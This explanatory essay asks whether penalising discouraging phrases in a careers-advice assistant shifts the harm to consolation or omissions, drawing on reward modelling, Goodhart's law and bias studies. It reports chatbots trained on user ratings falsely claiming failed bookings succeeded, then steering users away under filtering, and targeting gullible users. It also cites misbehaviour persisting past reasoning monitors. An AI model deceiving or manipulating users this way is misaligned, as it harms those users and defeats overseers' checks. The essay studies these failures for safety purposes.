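A bigger penalty reduces the total lowering only until the flagged phrases are gone. If the penalty is p for each unit of flagged lowering, then with the original values the total is E = (24 − p)/6 while some phrases remain. A penalty of 3 leaves phrases at 1, consolation at 2.5 and the total at 3.5. At a penalty of 6, phrases reach zero and the total falls to 3. Raising the penalty from 6 to 600 changes nothing, because no phrases remain to penalise.

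### What the parameters mean in practice

The satisfaction score gains w from the first unit of expectation-lowering. If users give their rating at the end of the chat, before any result has arrived, w could be small or even negative. Halving w would halve E in every case above, which is the argument for changing the reward instead of the wording.

The parameter b measures how quickly that gain runs out. The crude satisfaction formula has b = 0, so it predicts residue without displacement. Real ratings probably level off, because a five-star scale has a maximum and a nurse who has already settled for her current job can't lower her ambitions much further. But nobody appears to have measured b for this kind of advice, and the case for displacement depends more on b than on the size of the incentive.

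The value of c is what the system gives up by using a carrier more heavily. A reply full of consolation may lose marks for helpfulness. Many developers also add a cost for moving away from the original model, in the form that *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes:

new reward = reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the original model

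The KL divergence measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the old model's. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change, as the carrier costs do here. A larger β loosens the restraint from the KL divergence, which corresponds to a lower c, so the penalty on phrases removes less of the effect.

How strongly a carrier affects readers also matters, because the model measures distortion per unit of lowering. If reordering three sentences barely changes what people aim for, as the corrected estimates for nudges suggest it might, a system would have to distort its replies a great deal to lower expectations much that way. Ordering would then be a poor substitute, like the one in the last row of the table. Selective detail is more worrying, since leaving out a bursary takes no extra words.

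### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this AI safety problem "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if programmers penalise the action that is best by a system's criterion, the next-best action may be a very similar one that narrowly escapes the penalty.

In the example there, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and helps take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, and the plan changes to cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, and it considers researching a new one. After later patches, it proposes using an outside machine to administer heroin, then paying humans to do it, then advertising to persuade people to take it voluntarily. After the final patch, it goes back to helping with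 the garbage. But it later becomes too capable for anyone to edit, and finds that it can alter brains to produce their own opiates.

Arbital lists three preconditions. The system must be searching for options that meet some criterion, and an option similar to the blocked one must be able to meet it too. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options, unlike tic-tac-toe, where a programmer can check every square. The designers must also be unable to specify exactly what they value, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win. Careers advice seems to meet all three preconditions. A reward that rises as expectations fall can favour many replies, nobody can list every discouraging way to describe medical school, and a list of phrases doesn't define good advice.

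The AI in the story finds new strategies only as it grows more capable, so each patch works for a while. But the careers assistant is a language model, which can already console people and choose which facts to mention. It could therefore shift to lowering expectations in these ways during the same training run that introduces the penalty.

The reward that Baldo and colleagues used in 2026 has much the same form as a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, although it starts from a learned measure of quality and a language model keeps writing new penalties. Every five training steps, that model read 32 replies and looked for bad habits among the higher-scoring ones. A commenter on Arbital's page objected that nobody is likely to build a system of this kind, because the approach looks bound to fail.

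Baldo and colleagues' list of 20 penalties may contain an example of this pattern. Five of the penalties target unrequested explanation, such as a short lecture on the nervous system before a breathing exercise. The model proposed them at training steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, even though a separate check was meant to reject overlapping penalties. Perhaps the counsellor kept finding versions of the habit that the existing wording didn't cover. Or the habit may simply have persisted while the model described it in different ways. The researchers didn't test which explanation is right.

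They also tried correcting the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply showed none of the penalised habits, then started training again. Quality rose and then fell as before, and the habits that emerged were mostly different. One new penalty targeted curt replies such as "Night.", whereas most of the old ones had targeted padding. This is evidence that fixing known faults can leave others for the model to exploit. It doesn't show displacement as defined here, because the experiment replaced the reward and didn't measure whether the new habits had the same effect as the old ones.

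### Goodhart's law and the multitask model

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. It applies twice when developers penalise discouraging phrases. Satisfaction becomes a less reliable measure of welfare once a system can raise it by lowering people's aims, and counting phrases becomes a less reliable way to detect discouragement once the system is penalised for using them. In the two-carrier model, 2 units of phrases originally accompany a total effect of 4. After the penalty, the phrases disappear but the total effect is still 3, so an auditor relying on the original ratio would wrongly infer that there was no effect.

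Economists explain a similar shift in workers' behaviour. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who pays someone to do several things but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In a more blatant case from 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

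In the model, a worker puts effort into two tasks, at a personal cost. The worker increases effort on each task until the extra pay equals the extra cost. Suppose the cost depends only on total effort, so that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. If only basic skills earn a bonus, every hour spent on creative thinking gives up some pay, so the worker moves those hours to basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best of the contracts they consider pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus.

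The developer's penalty on phrases pushes a system towards bad behaviour that nobody measures, whereas the employer's bonus draws effort away from good work that goes unmeasured. The cause of displacement also differs, since it happens in the two-carrier model because the reward levels off and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because tasks compete for the same effort.

Carriers can also compete, for example when a reply has a word limit. We can represent this by adding a shared cost of x₁·x₂ to the two-carrier model. With w = 12, b = 0 and c = 2, each carrier now starts at 4. Blocking the phrases raises consolation from 4 to 6, while the total falls from 8 to 6. Displacement can therefore occur even if satisfaction never levels off.

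Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI. In their version, a system divides limited effort among several qualities, and its evaluation covers only some of them. They use λ for how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the system's behaviour. A quality outside the evaluation keeps only 1 − λ of its proper weight. If λ is 0.5 and nobody scores whether a reply is complete, completeness counts for half of what it should. Assuming λ is above zero, they prove that the system will put less effort than is ideal into such qualities, whatever training method its developers use. If training taught the system the designer's real goal, λ would shrink and so would the distortion.

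### Could a penalty teach the general rule?

The main argument against expecting displacement is that an assistant might learn a general rule from penalties on particular phrases. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed "learning patches". If a cleaning robot gets separate patches against breaking white vases, blue vases and red vases, it might learn not to break vases at all. An assistant penalised for "unrealistic", "out of reach" and "don't get your hopes up" might likewise learn not to discourage people.

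Training gives some reason to expect this, because a penalty lowers the score of a whole reply and so affects everything that tends to appear alongside the phrase. In the example of the four replies to the nurse, suppose the two scoring 6 each contained both a blunt phrase and some consolation. Subtracting 4 from both would leave them at 2, below the average of 3, and the two plain replies would move above it. The penalty would then discourage consolation as well. Whether a penalty spreads to other carriers or displaces the effect onto them therefore depends partly on whether the carriers appeared in the same replies or in different ones, which developers can check before they train.

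*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more broadly that training on stand-ins for good behaviour can help produce the behaviour itself, and that current language models seem well aligned in some important ways. Experimental evidence also supports training on a concept instead of a list of words. To reduce a model's false claims, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise false claims and good corrections. They then used the probes' output as a reward. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model and performed as well on standard benchmarks.

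About 10 points of that 58-point gain came from a change in what the model wrote unprompted, and the rest came from having the model correct claims that a probe had flagged. The reward probes also measured the original model's activity instead of the trained model's, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own internal activity. Discouragement would be harder to probe for than false claims because, unlike falsity, it depends on the reader. A sentence about tuition can discourage one nurse and help another to plan.

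Baldo and colleagues found that penalties affected more than the examples that prompted them, but the effect didn't always extend from one habit to another. In conversations outside the training data, over 90% of replies from a model trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits by the end of training, with more than four per reply on average. With penalties, the average was below two. Quality in simulated counselling sessions was also higher with penalties, at 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 6 compared with 3.39. But replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties, despite five earlier penalties for other habits, until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

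What the system learns may depend on which rule is simplest. "Don't discourage people" is simpler than a list of 50 phrases, so a varied set of examples could teach a system that rule. But the right rule is to avoid lowering people's expectations without good reason, which is more complicated than either. A system that learned never to discourage anyone would tell the nurse that her 60% estimate was fine.

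### Telling the outcomes apart

Consolation and omissions can also lower people's expectations, but the training didn't penalise them. They should become less common along with the penalised phrases if the system has learned not to discourage people, and more common if the effect has moved.

The two-carrier model can include both processes. Suppose the system has partly learned the general rule, so the penalty on phrases also acts as a penalty of s on each unit of consolation. With the original values, consolation settles at (12 − s)/4 once the phrases are gone.

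| Outcome | Spillover, s | Flagged phrases | Consolation | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Displacement only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Displacement with some generalisation | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The two cancel out | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mostly generalisation | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A system that offers more consolation after a penalty may still have learned something general. In the third row, consolation rises by a quarter while the total effect falls by more than a third. The total effect is what matters for the nurse, so an experiment should also include an effect-based audit.

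The experiment also needs a second copy of the system, trained for just as long on the same reward but without the penalty, because bad habits can increase during training anyway. In Baldo and colleagues' run without penalties, the average number of habits per reply almost tripled. Researchers who compared the system only before and after training could therefore mistake ordinary drift for displacement.

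Developers must leave at least one carrier of the effect out of the penalty and any later correction. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can still measure alignment. If consolation rises and they penalise that too, they will need another carrier to test whether the effect has moved again.

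## Has this shift been observed in AI systems or in people?

Researchers have observed parts of this shift, but no published study appears to combine a reward for wellbeing, a penalty on discouraging phrases and a measurement of what people aim for afterwards. In the closest experiment, simulated users rated a chatbot's replies, and a filter removed its most harmful conversations from training. The chatbot stopped learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking. The other evidence comes from studies of racial bias in language models and of people who write or sell under rules about what they may say. Most of it shows that such rules can leave hidden bias or bad news in place, not that they increase it.

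### The booking experiment

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in training a chatbot directly on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated sixteenth.

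There were four tasks, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them. In each task the ratings favoured something other than good help.

| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing that a booking had failed | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if it had not tried to book |
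| Action advice | A good experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking task is the most similar to the nurse's case. A user asks the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so training taught it not to. Usually it claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned the plan instead, asking, for example, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who drops the trip has no failed booking to complain about, so the chatbot gets a better rating by getting people to want less.

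The researchers then tried four versions of a filter. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and removed any it judged harmful. One version gave the judge a general instruction to look for harm, another gave it a set of written principles, and a third had it score harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them, which makes it the closest to a penalty.

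Filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, and this happened with all four versions. In the two-carrier model, the false claim was the flagged carrier and the doubt about the trip was the unflagged one. Some steering had also appeared in unfiltered training, but with filtering it replaced lying as the chatbot's way of avoiding a bad rating. Of the results covered here, this is the closest to displacement.

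Williams and colleagues showed the judge the hidden error and told it that concealing errors from the user was deception. It still approved many conversations in which the chatbot steered the user away. Each of these messages could pass for considerate advice. A friend might well ask about the weather in New York, for example.

The simulated error message weakens the result because it ended with an instruction not to suggest making the booking after an error. This may have been meant to stop the chatbot from offering to try again, but it could also have made steering easier to discover. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can favour steering over lying once both are available to the chatbot, but it gives less evidence about how often a chatbot would start steering without a hint.

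In the action-advice task, the researchers also had another model estimate how likely the simulated user was to take the harmful action after reading the chatbot's reply. Many of the conversations that passed the filter still led users to go ahead. The chatbot was encouraging users rather than lowering their expectations, but the judge still approved messages that changed decisions in the way the filter was meant to prevent.

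The filter detected harm better in the other two tasks, therapy talk and political questions. Conversations that passed it there were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output, but the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. Filtering often reduced harm across the four tasks, though no version of it was clearly the best.

### Rare targets, safety data and benchmark scores

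In the first runs of the therapy task, every simulated user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed susceptible users, who rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit, with others who didn't. The chatbot could read short notes on each user's background, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating nearly everyone else properly.

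The chatbot could identify gullible users without being told who they were. In a further run, half the users were susceptible and the only relevant clue in the notes was a favourite colour. The chatbot learned that users who liked red, but not those who liked blue, would reward bad advice. In another run, the opening situations were identical for both groups, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by talking to them. It made more mistakes, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

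A careers assistant might likewise discourage only the few people who would be glad to settle for a smaller plan. If 2% of the nurses who used it were like this, an auditor who tested it with 100 randomly chosen nurses would expect to include two of them. An audit therefore needs enough people to make it likely that some of them are included.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. They used two public collections of harmless and harmful replies, which made up 75% of the training data in some runs. The chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy task almost as much as before.

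Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the problem. The researchers ran two benchmarks of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Chatbots trained on bad ratings often scored the same as before. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data made some chatbots look less harmful than before training, although it did little to improve their behaviour in the therapy task.

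Those benchmarks weren't designed to find this kind of harm. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the toxicity test has the model finish incomplete sentences. Neither test has the model respond to a gullible patient. A chatbot can pass them without concealing anything and still give some users bad advice, so the scores are better evidence of a gap in the tests than of concealment.

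Asking the chatbot for its reasons didn't help much either. In some runs the researchers had it write private notes before each reply, where it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's wellbeing. The researchers warn that such notes may not reflect what produced the reply. A careers assistant's professed concern for the nurse would therefore be weak evidence that its advice was sound. In experiments that trained models against monitors of their written reasoning, misbehaviour could continue after the monitor stopped detecting it.

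### How far the booking result carries over

Every user in the experiment was a language model. A real traveller might ignore a remark about the weather, or find it irritating and give a bad rating. Williams and colleagues didn't test how people would react, partly because exposing them to a manipulative chatbot would be unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found related effects in people evaluating a model's answers.

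The models were also small. Without filtering, three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, produced similar harms. Commercial assistants in 2026 are far more capable. They may be better at subtle steering, but the models that developers use as judges may also be better at spotting it. We can't tell from a 2024 experiment which improvement matters more.

A trip to New York is also quite different from a career in medicine, because someone who is put off booking a flight can change their mind the next morning and usually loses little. The conversations in these tasks lasted one or two turns, whereas a person might talk to a careers assistant for months. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. They also counted messages that discouraged booking but didn't measure how many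 simulated users lost interest in the trip.

The reward also differed. The chatbot was rewarded immediately for steering the user because it couldn't provide what the user wanted, but a careers assistant rated at the end of the chat might not score any higher for discouraging the nurse.

The experiment was in one respect a harder test than a phrase penalty would be, because the judge looked for harm of any kind. A list of discouraging phrases covers much less and would not flag, for example, a question about the weather.

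### Racial bias before and after preference training

Language models learn stereotypes from the text they train on. Developers then train many of them on which replies people prefer, which makes openly racist statements rarer. Researchers have checked whether subtler forms of the same bias become rarer too.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in either African American English or Standardized American English and asked them to predict what the writer was like. Many of the texts were paired, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its equivalent in standard grammar. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers called any difference in predictions between the dialects covert bias, and compared it with overt bias, which they measured by asking the models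 about African Americans directly.

The two measures diverged most in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in the study that were trained with human feedback. The adjectives these models most strongly linked to African Americans were all positive, such as "brilliant" and "intelligent", while those they most strongly linked to writers of African American English were all negative, such as "lazy" and "suspicious".

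That contrast alone doesn't show what the training changed. A preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), compares GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which wasn't trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the overt adjectives scored −0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The covert ones scored −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

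Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, addressed that weakness by doing the training themselves. They applied three common preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B, then varied the data, training length and starting model. Covert bias barely changed under any of the methods, while overt bias changed more. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked two smaller Llama models during training. In the larger of the two, explicit bias fell almost to zero while implicit bias stayed about the same.

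The exception is *Aligned but Blind*, in which Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained to be helpful and safe. In explicit prompts, they asked how far the model agreed that "black" goes with, say, a revolver and "white" with a wallet. In implicit prompts, they had the model pair the words itself. The trained version agreed with far fewer of the explicit statements but produced more of the stereotyped pairings, which an unbiased model would produce about 50% of the time.

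| Study | Models compared | Visible bias | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | −0.22 → 1.05 (higher is more favourable) | −1.15 → −1.03 |
| Barnhart and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, before and after training | Changed somewhat | Barely changed |
| *Explicit vs. Implicit* | Llama 3.2 3B, during training | Fell almost to zero | Stayed about the same |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, base and trained | 49.6% → 8.1% | 64.1% → 91.4% |

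In three of the four comparisons, hidden bias stayed roughly the same, which is residue, since displacement would require an increase. Perhaps this is to be expected, because nothing in the training was designed to reward bias. The hidden stereotypes came from the original training text, and the preference training left them mostly unchanged. A careers assistant trained on satisfaction scores would keep being rewarded for lowering people's aims, so it could behave worse than these models did.

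The rewards may not have been entirely neutral, though. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found reward models often rate text in African American English less favourably. If so, preference training could unintentionally reinforce a covert bias.

The increase that Sun and colleagues found looks like displacement, but they explain it differently. They found that when a prompt left it unclear whether "black" and "white" meant races or colours, the trained versions of smaller Llama models were less likely than the base versions to represent the words as races. They suggest that this kept the safety training from taking effect. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the stereotyped pairings dropped to 38.5%. Making the smaller trained model represent "black" and "white" as races also reduced the bias, from 97.3% to 71.2%.

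This explanation casts doubt on the measurement, because a model that reads "black" as a colour may be pairing a colour, rather than a race, with a revolver. It also suggests that safety training can affect implicit behaviour when the model recognises the subject. The same might hold for discouragement, so an assistant could be careful with a user who asks whether she is good enough for medical school but careless with one who asks only how long the course takes.

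In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on seven kinds of task and concluded that safety training redirects bias to less obvious tasks. Their averages don't fit that conclusion well. When models had to choose between social groups for a position of authority, they refused 16% of the time, but 98% of the answers they did give were stereotyped. When they completed sentences, a less obvious task, the stereotyped share was lower, at about 82%. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools. They compared finished models, so they couldn't observe bias moving during training.

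They also found that models refused negative associations with low-status groups more often than positive associations with high-status groups. For caste, models refused 8.7% of the negative prompts and 1.0% of the positive ones. An assistant could similarly discourage the nurse by praising a biology graduate's prospects warmly and the nurse's only politely, and a filter for negative wording would have nothing to remove.

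In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) trained models to treat tweets in both dialects alike. For some stereotypes, this reduced bias when a model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently when it judged two side by side. The models were also more biased when the prompt named the dialect, and overt bias remained strong after the training. Barnhart and colleagues also found unfavourable overt associations with African Americans in all their models. So visible bias doesn't always disappear first, and the clear split between GPT-3.5's overt and covert answers may be partly due to how OpenAI trained that model.

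### Lower targets for some users

Bias in career advice is closer to the subject, because it affects what the assistant tells people to aim for. In the most recent test, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) first had language models recommend a salary to ask for in a negotiation. Across 6,000 queries, stating that the candidate was a man raised the recommended figure by $2,408 on average, with a margin of error of about $300. The second experiment gave only a name, and all four models recommended higher salaries to candidates with male names, over 80,000 queries in total. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, small in some models and moderate in others. The advice also differed on other terms of employment.

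Such a test can reveal lowered expectations even when no message contains a discouraging phrase. A woman who is told to ask for $90,000 may find the advice encouraging, and the problem appears only when her figure is compared with the $92,400 that a man would have been told to ask for. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) describes a similar test, which keeps the city and year the same so that ordinary differences in pay don't obscure the effect of the user's identity.

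The gap doesn't show which figure is right. If a well-informed adviser would recommend $90,000 to anyone, the assistant is inflating men's targets and giving women accurate ones. The advice is about what to ask for, and a lower request could help keep women's pay below men's, though someone might defend the lower figure as realistic because employers pay women less. An auditor would still need reference advice to decide how much of the gap is unwarranted lowering.

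Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues found that the language models they tested matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The jobs most strongly linked to the dialect, such as cook, soldier and guard, generally don't require a degree, while those with the weakest link, such as psychologist, professor and economist, generally do. If a careers assistant made the same associations, two nurses who asked it the same question in different dialects could come away with different ideas of their options.

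The studies of salaries and occupations measured what models recommended, not what people aimed for after reading the recommendations. They also examined finished models, so they can't show that a satisfaction reward or a penalty on phrases caused the differences. They do show that current systems already vary the level of ambition they recommend, in ways that someone reading a single reply wouldn't notice.

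### Companies that avoid listed words

People also change their wording when they know it is being judged against a list. The best measured case comes from company reports. Many investors use software to read them, and one common method is to count negative words. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Programs had previously relied on a general list from Harvard, which counts words like "liability" as negative even though they are routine in accounts. The new list soon became a standard tool.

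Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, used the publication of the list as a natural experiment. Companies that wanted their reports to score well with software now had a reason to avoid the listed words, though a weaker one if they had few automated readers. The researchers estimated how many automated readers a company could expect by looking at past downloads of its reports from the US regulator's website. They counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. Their main sample contained 324,607 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016.

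After 2011, companies with more automated readers cut back on the listed words. For each standard deviation of extra machine readership, reports contained about one fewer listed word per 1,000, a drop of roughly 5% from the average of 16.3. The use of negative words on the older Harvard list showed no such drop. Reports with high and low machine readership had followed similar trends until 2011, which makes it less likely that the change was already under way.

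The researchers also listed the words that became rarer. "Restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" had some of the largest falls, which ranged from 10% to 35%. These figures are less convincing because they compare all reports before 2011 with all reports after it, and the earlier period includes the financial crisis. Companies may have had less bad news to report after the crisis.

The main result is good evidence that writers drop words once they're on a list of penalized words and keep similar words that aren't. The researchers didn't find that companies used other negative words more, so the result isn't evidence of displacement. They also measured only wording, not what investors believed after reading the reports. A count of listed words would look the same whether a company had hidden a problem, described it in other words or solved it.

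Managers may also change how they sound. In 43,462 recordings of calls with investors between 2010 and 2016, voice-analysis software rated managers as sounding more positive at companies with more automated readers, by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of machine readership. The researchers suggest that managers adapt their speech because they expect software to analyse it. But this part of the study has no comparison from before such software existed, and large or fashionable companies might attract both automated readers and cheerful managers.

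Unlike a careers assistant, companies gain when readers expect more. They also know the rule, so a manager can look up the list, run a draft through the software and replace the words it flags. Cao and colleagues cite reports that investor-relations departments do this. A language model in training may never see the list. Displacement can still arise, but only if the model happens to produce suitable substitutes, whereas a manager can look for them.

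### German references and American estate agents

Section 109 of Germany's Trade Regulation Code gives employees a right to a written reference, which must cover their performance and conduct if they ask for that. German courts expect the reference to be truthful but also benevolent, so that it doesn't needlessly damage the employee's career. Employers have responded by using degrees of praise as grades. "Always to our fullest satisfaction" means excellent, "to our full satisfaction" means average, "to our satisfaction" means barely adequate, and "made an effort" means the employee failed.

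The same section forbids wording meant to convey something other than what it appears to say, yet the scale is still in use, and guides for job applicants explain how to read it. The harsh phrases are gone, but readers can still find the bad news. That news is often accurate, so the scale is often a way to give honest criticism under a rule that discourages plain criticism. A careers assistant that could no longer tell the nurse her plan was unlikely to work might develop softer ways to give her a warning she ought to hear.

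But the code depends on shared knowledge. Employers choose a phrase because they expect recruiters to recognise its grade, and recruiters recognise it because they have read many references. The nurse has no similar way to decode the assistant's phrasing. She might still draw conclusions from faint praise, as readers do from the philosophy professor's letter in Grice's example, but less predictably than a recruiter would. The reference also affects what a recruiter expects of the employee, but does not directly affect what the employee expects of herself.

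In the United States, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 made it illegal to refuse someone a home because of their race. To check for violations, investigators use paired tests, in which two people with matched finances and housing needs, one white and one from a minority group, visit the same agent. The investigators then compare how the agent treats them. A national study funded by the Department of Housing and Urban Development in 2012 found that open refusals to meet minority clients had become much rarer since the first national study in 1977, but agents mentioned roughly 17% fewer homes to Black homebuyers than to their white counterparts. Hofmann and colleagues describe experiments in which callers who sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get viewings in mostly white areas.

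An agent who mentions fewer homes is using selective detail, and a client who can't compare her treatment with another client's may think she had excellent service. But the studies don't show that the law caused agents to hold back listings. Agents may have already done so before the law, while also refusing some clients openly. Agents also know the law, and some deliberately look for ways around it, although others may act on assumptions about where a client would like to live. The testers aren't really looking for a home, so the tests can't show whether real buyers lower their expectations after hearing about fewer homes.

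## How much can an auditor learn from reading the messages?

An auditor who reads enough messages can find out what an assistant tells people, what it leaves out and whether it treats similar users differently. The auditor can't tell from reading alone how much the messages change what people expect or aim for, and counting suspicious phrases is a poor way to estimate it. In the largest experiment on this question, an AI model used manipulative wording more than three times as often under one set of instructions as under another, but its effect on people's views on public policy did not detectably differ.

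Most of the evidence comes from experiments on politics, shopping, vaccines and customer service, so it applies here by analogy. Audits of salary advice are closer to the nurse's case, but they compared what models recommended and didn't measure how readers responded.

### Does suspicious wording predict the effect?

If the content of an assistant's messages predicted how harmful it is, auditors could estimate the harm before anyone uses it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked for such a link in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

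Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a proposed reform of farm subsidies. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction. Under explicit steering, the model was also instructed to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Under non-explicit steering, it was given only the goal. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

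A language-model judge searched the policy conversations for eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so an auditor who counted cues would conclude that the non-explicit version was 71% better. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four measures of belief and behaviour, and on three of them both versions had more effect than the cards.

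In finance, explicit steering strengthened more people's existing beliefs, and in health it brought more people over to the opposite side, but on most other measures the two versions again didn't differ significantly. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations because they hadn't checked the judge's accuracy on the other subjects. The policy result doesn't prove that the cues were useless. If participants were split equally among the three subjects, about 1,100 people discussed policy with each version, and a study could easily miss a gap of three or four percentage points between groups of that size.

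Akbulut and colleagues also checked individual cues. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups. If fear appeals put people off, filtering them out could make a model more persuasive. But these correlations are exploratory. The researchers didn't correct them for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance, and they revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering. The model may also have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

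Removing most of the cues may have made so little difference because both versions still argued for only one side, a form of selective detail that none of the eight cues covers. The number of cues also depends on the user. The model used more with simulated participants than with real ones, so an auditor who tests an assistant only on simulated users may get the rate wrong.

None of this makes the cues acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of trying to bypass someone's reasoning from the harm that follows if the attempt succeeds. A content audit can measure the attempts, but the study's results give little reason to use it to estimate the consequences.

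### Mild messages can do more harm in total

Flagged messages can also be the most harmful ones individually and still cause little of the total harm. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined experiments on 18,725 people with records of what Facebook users saw during the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. They treated a story's impact as the product of its persuasiveness and its reach:

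impact = effect per view × number of views

In the experiments, researchers showed people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured how their intention to get vaccinated changed. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced intentions most per view but received only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine had an estimated 46 times as much total impact as the flagged posts.

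The most-viewed story was about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes it as a true story in a reputable newspaper. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was responsible. The story received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts combined.

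The same arithmetic applies to a careers assistant. Suppose 1,000 of its replies call medical school "unrealistic", and each lowers the reader's estimate of her chances by 10 percentage points more than reference advice would. Another 200,000 replies quote only the general admission rate, and each lowers the estimate by 2 points more than reference advice would. The blunt replies add up to 10,000 points of harm and the selective ones to 400,000. A penalty that eliminated every blunt reply would therefore remove about 2% of the harm, even if no other harmful replies replaced them.

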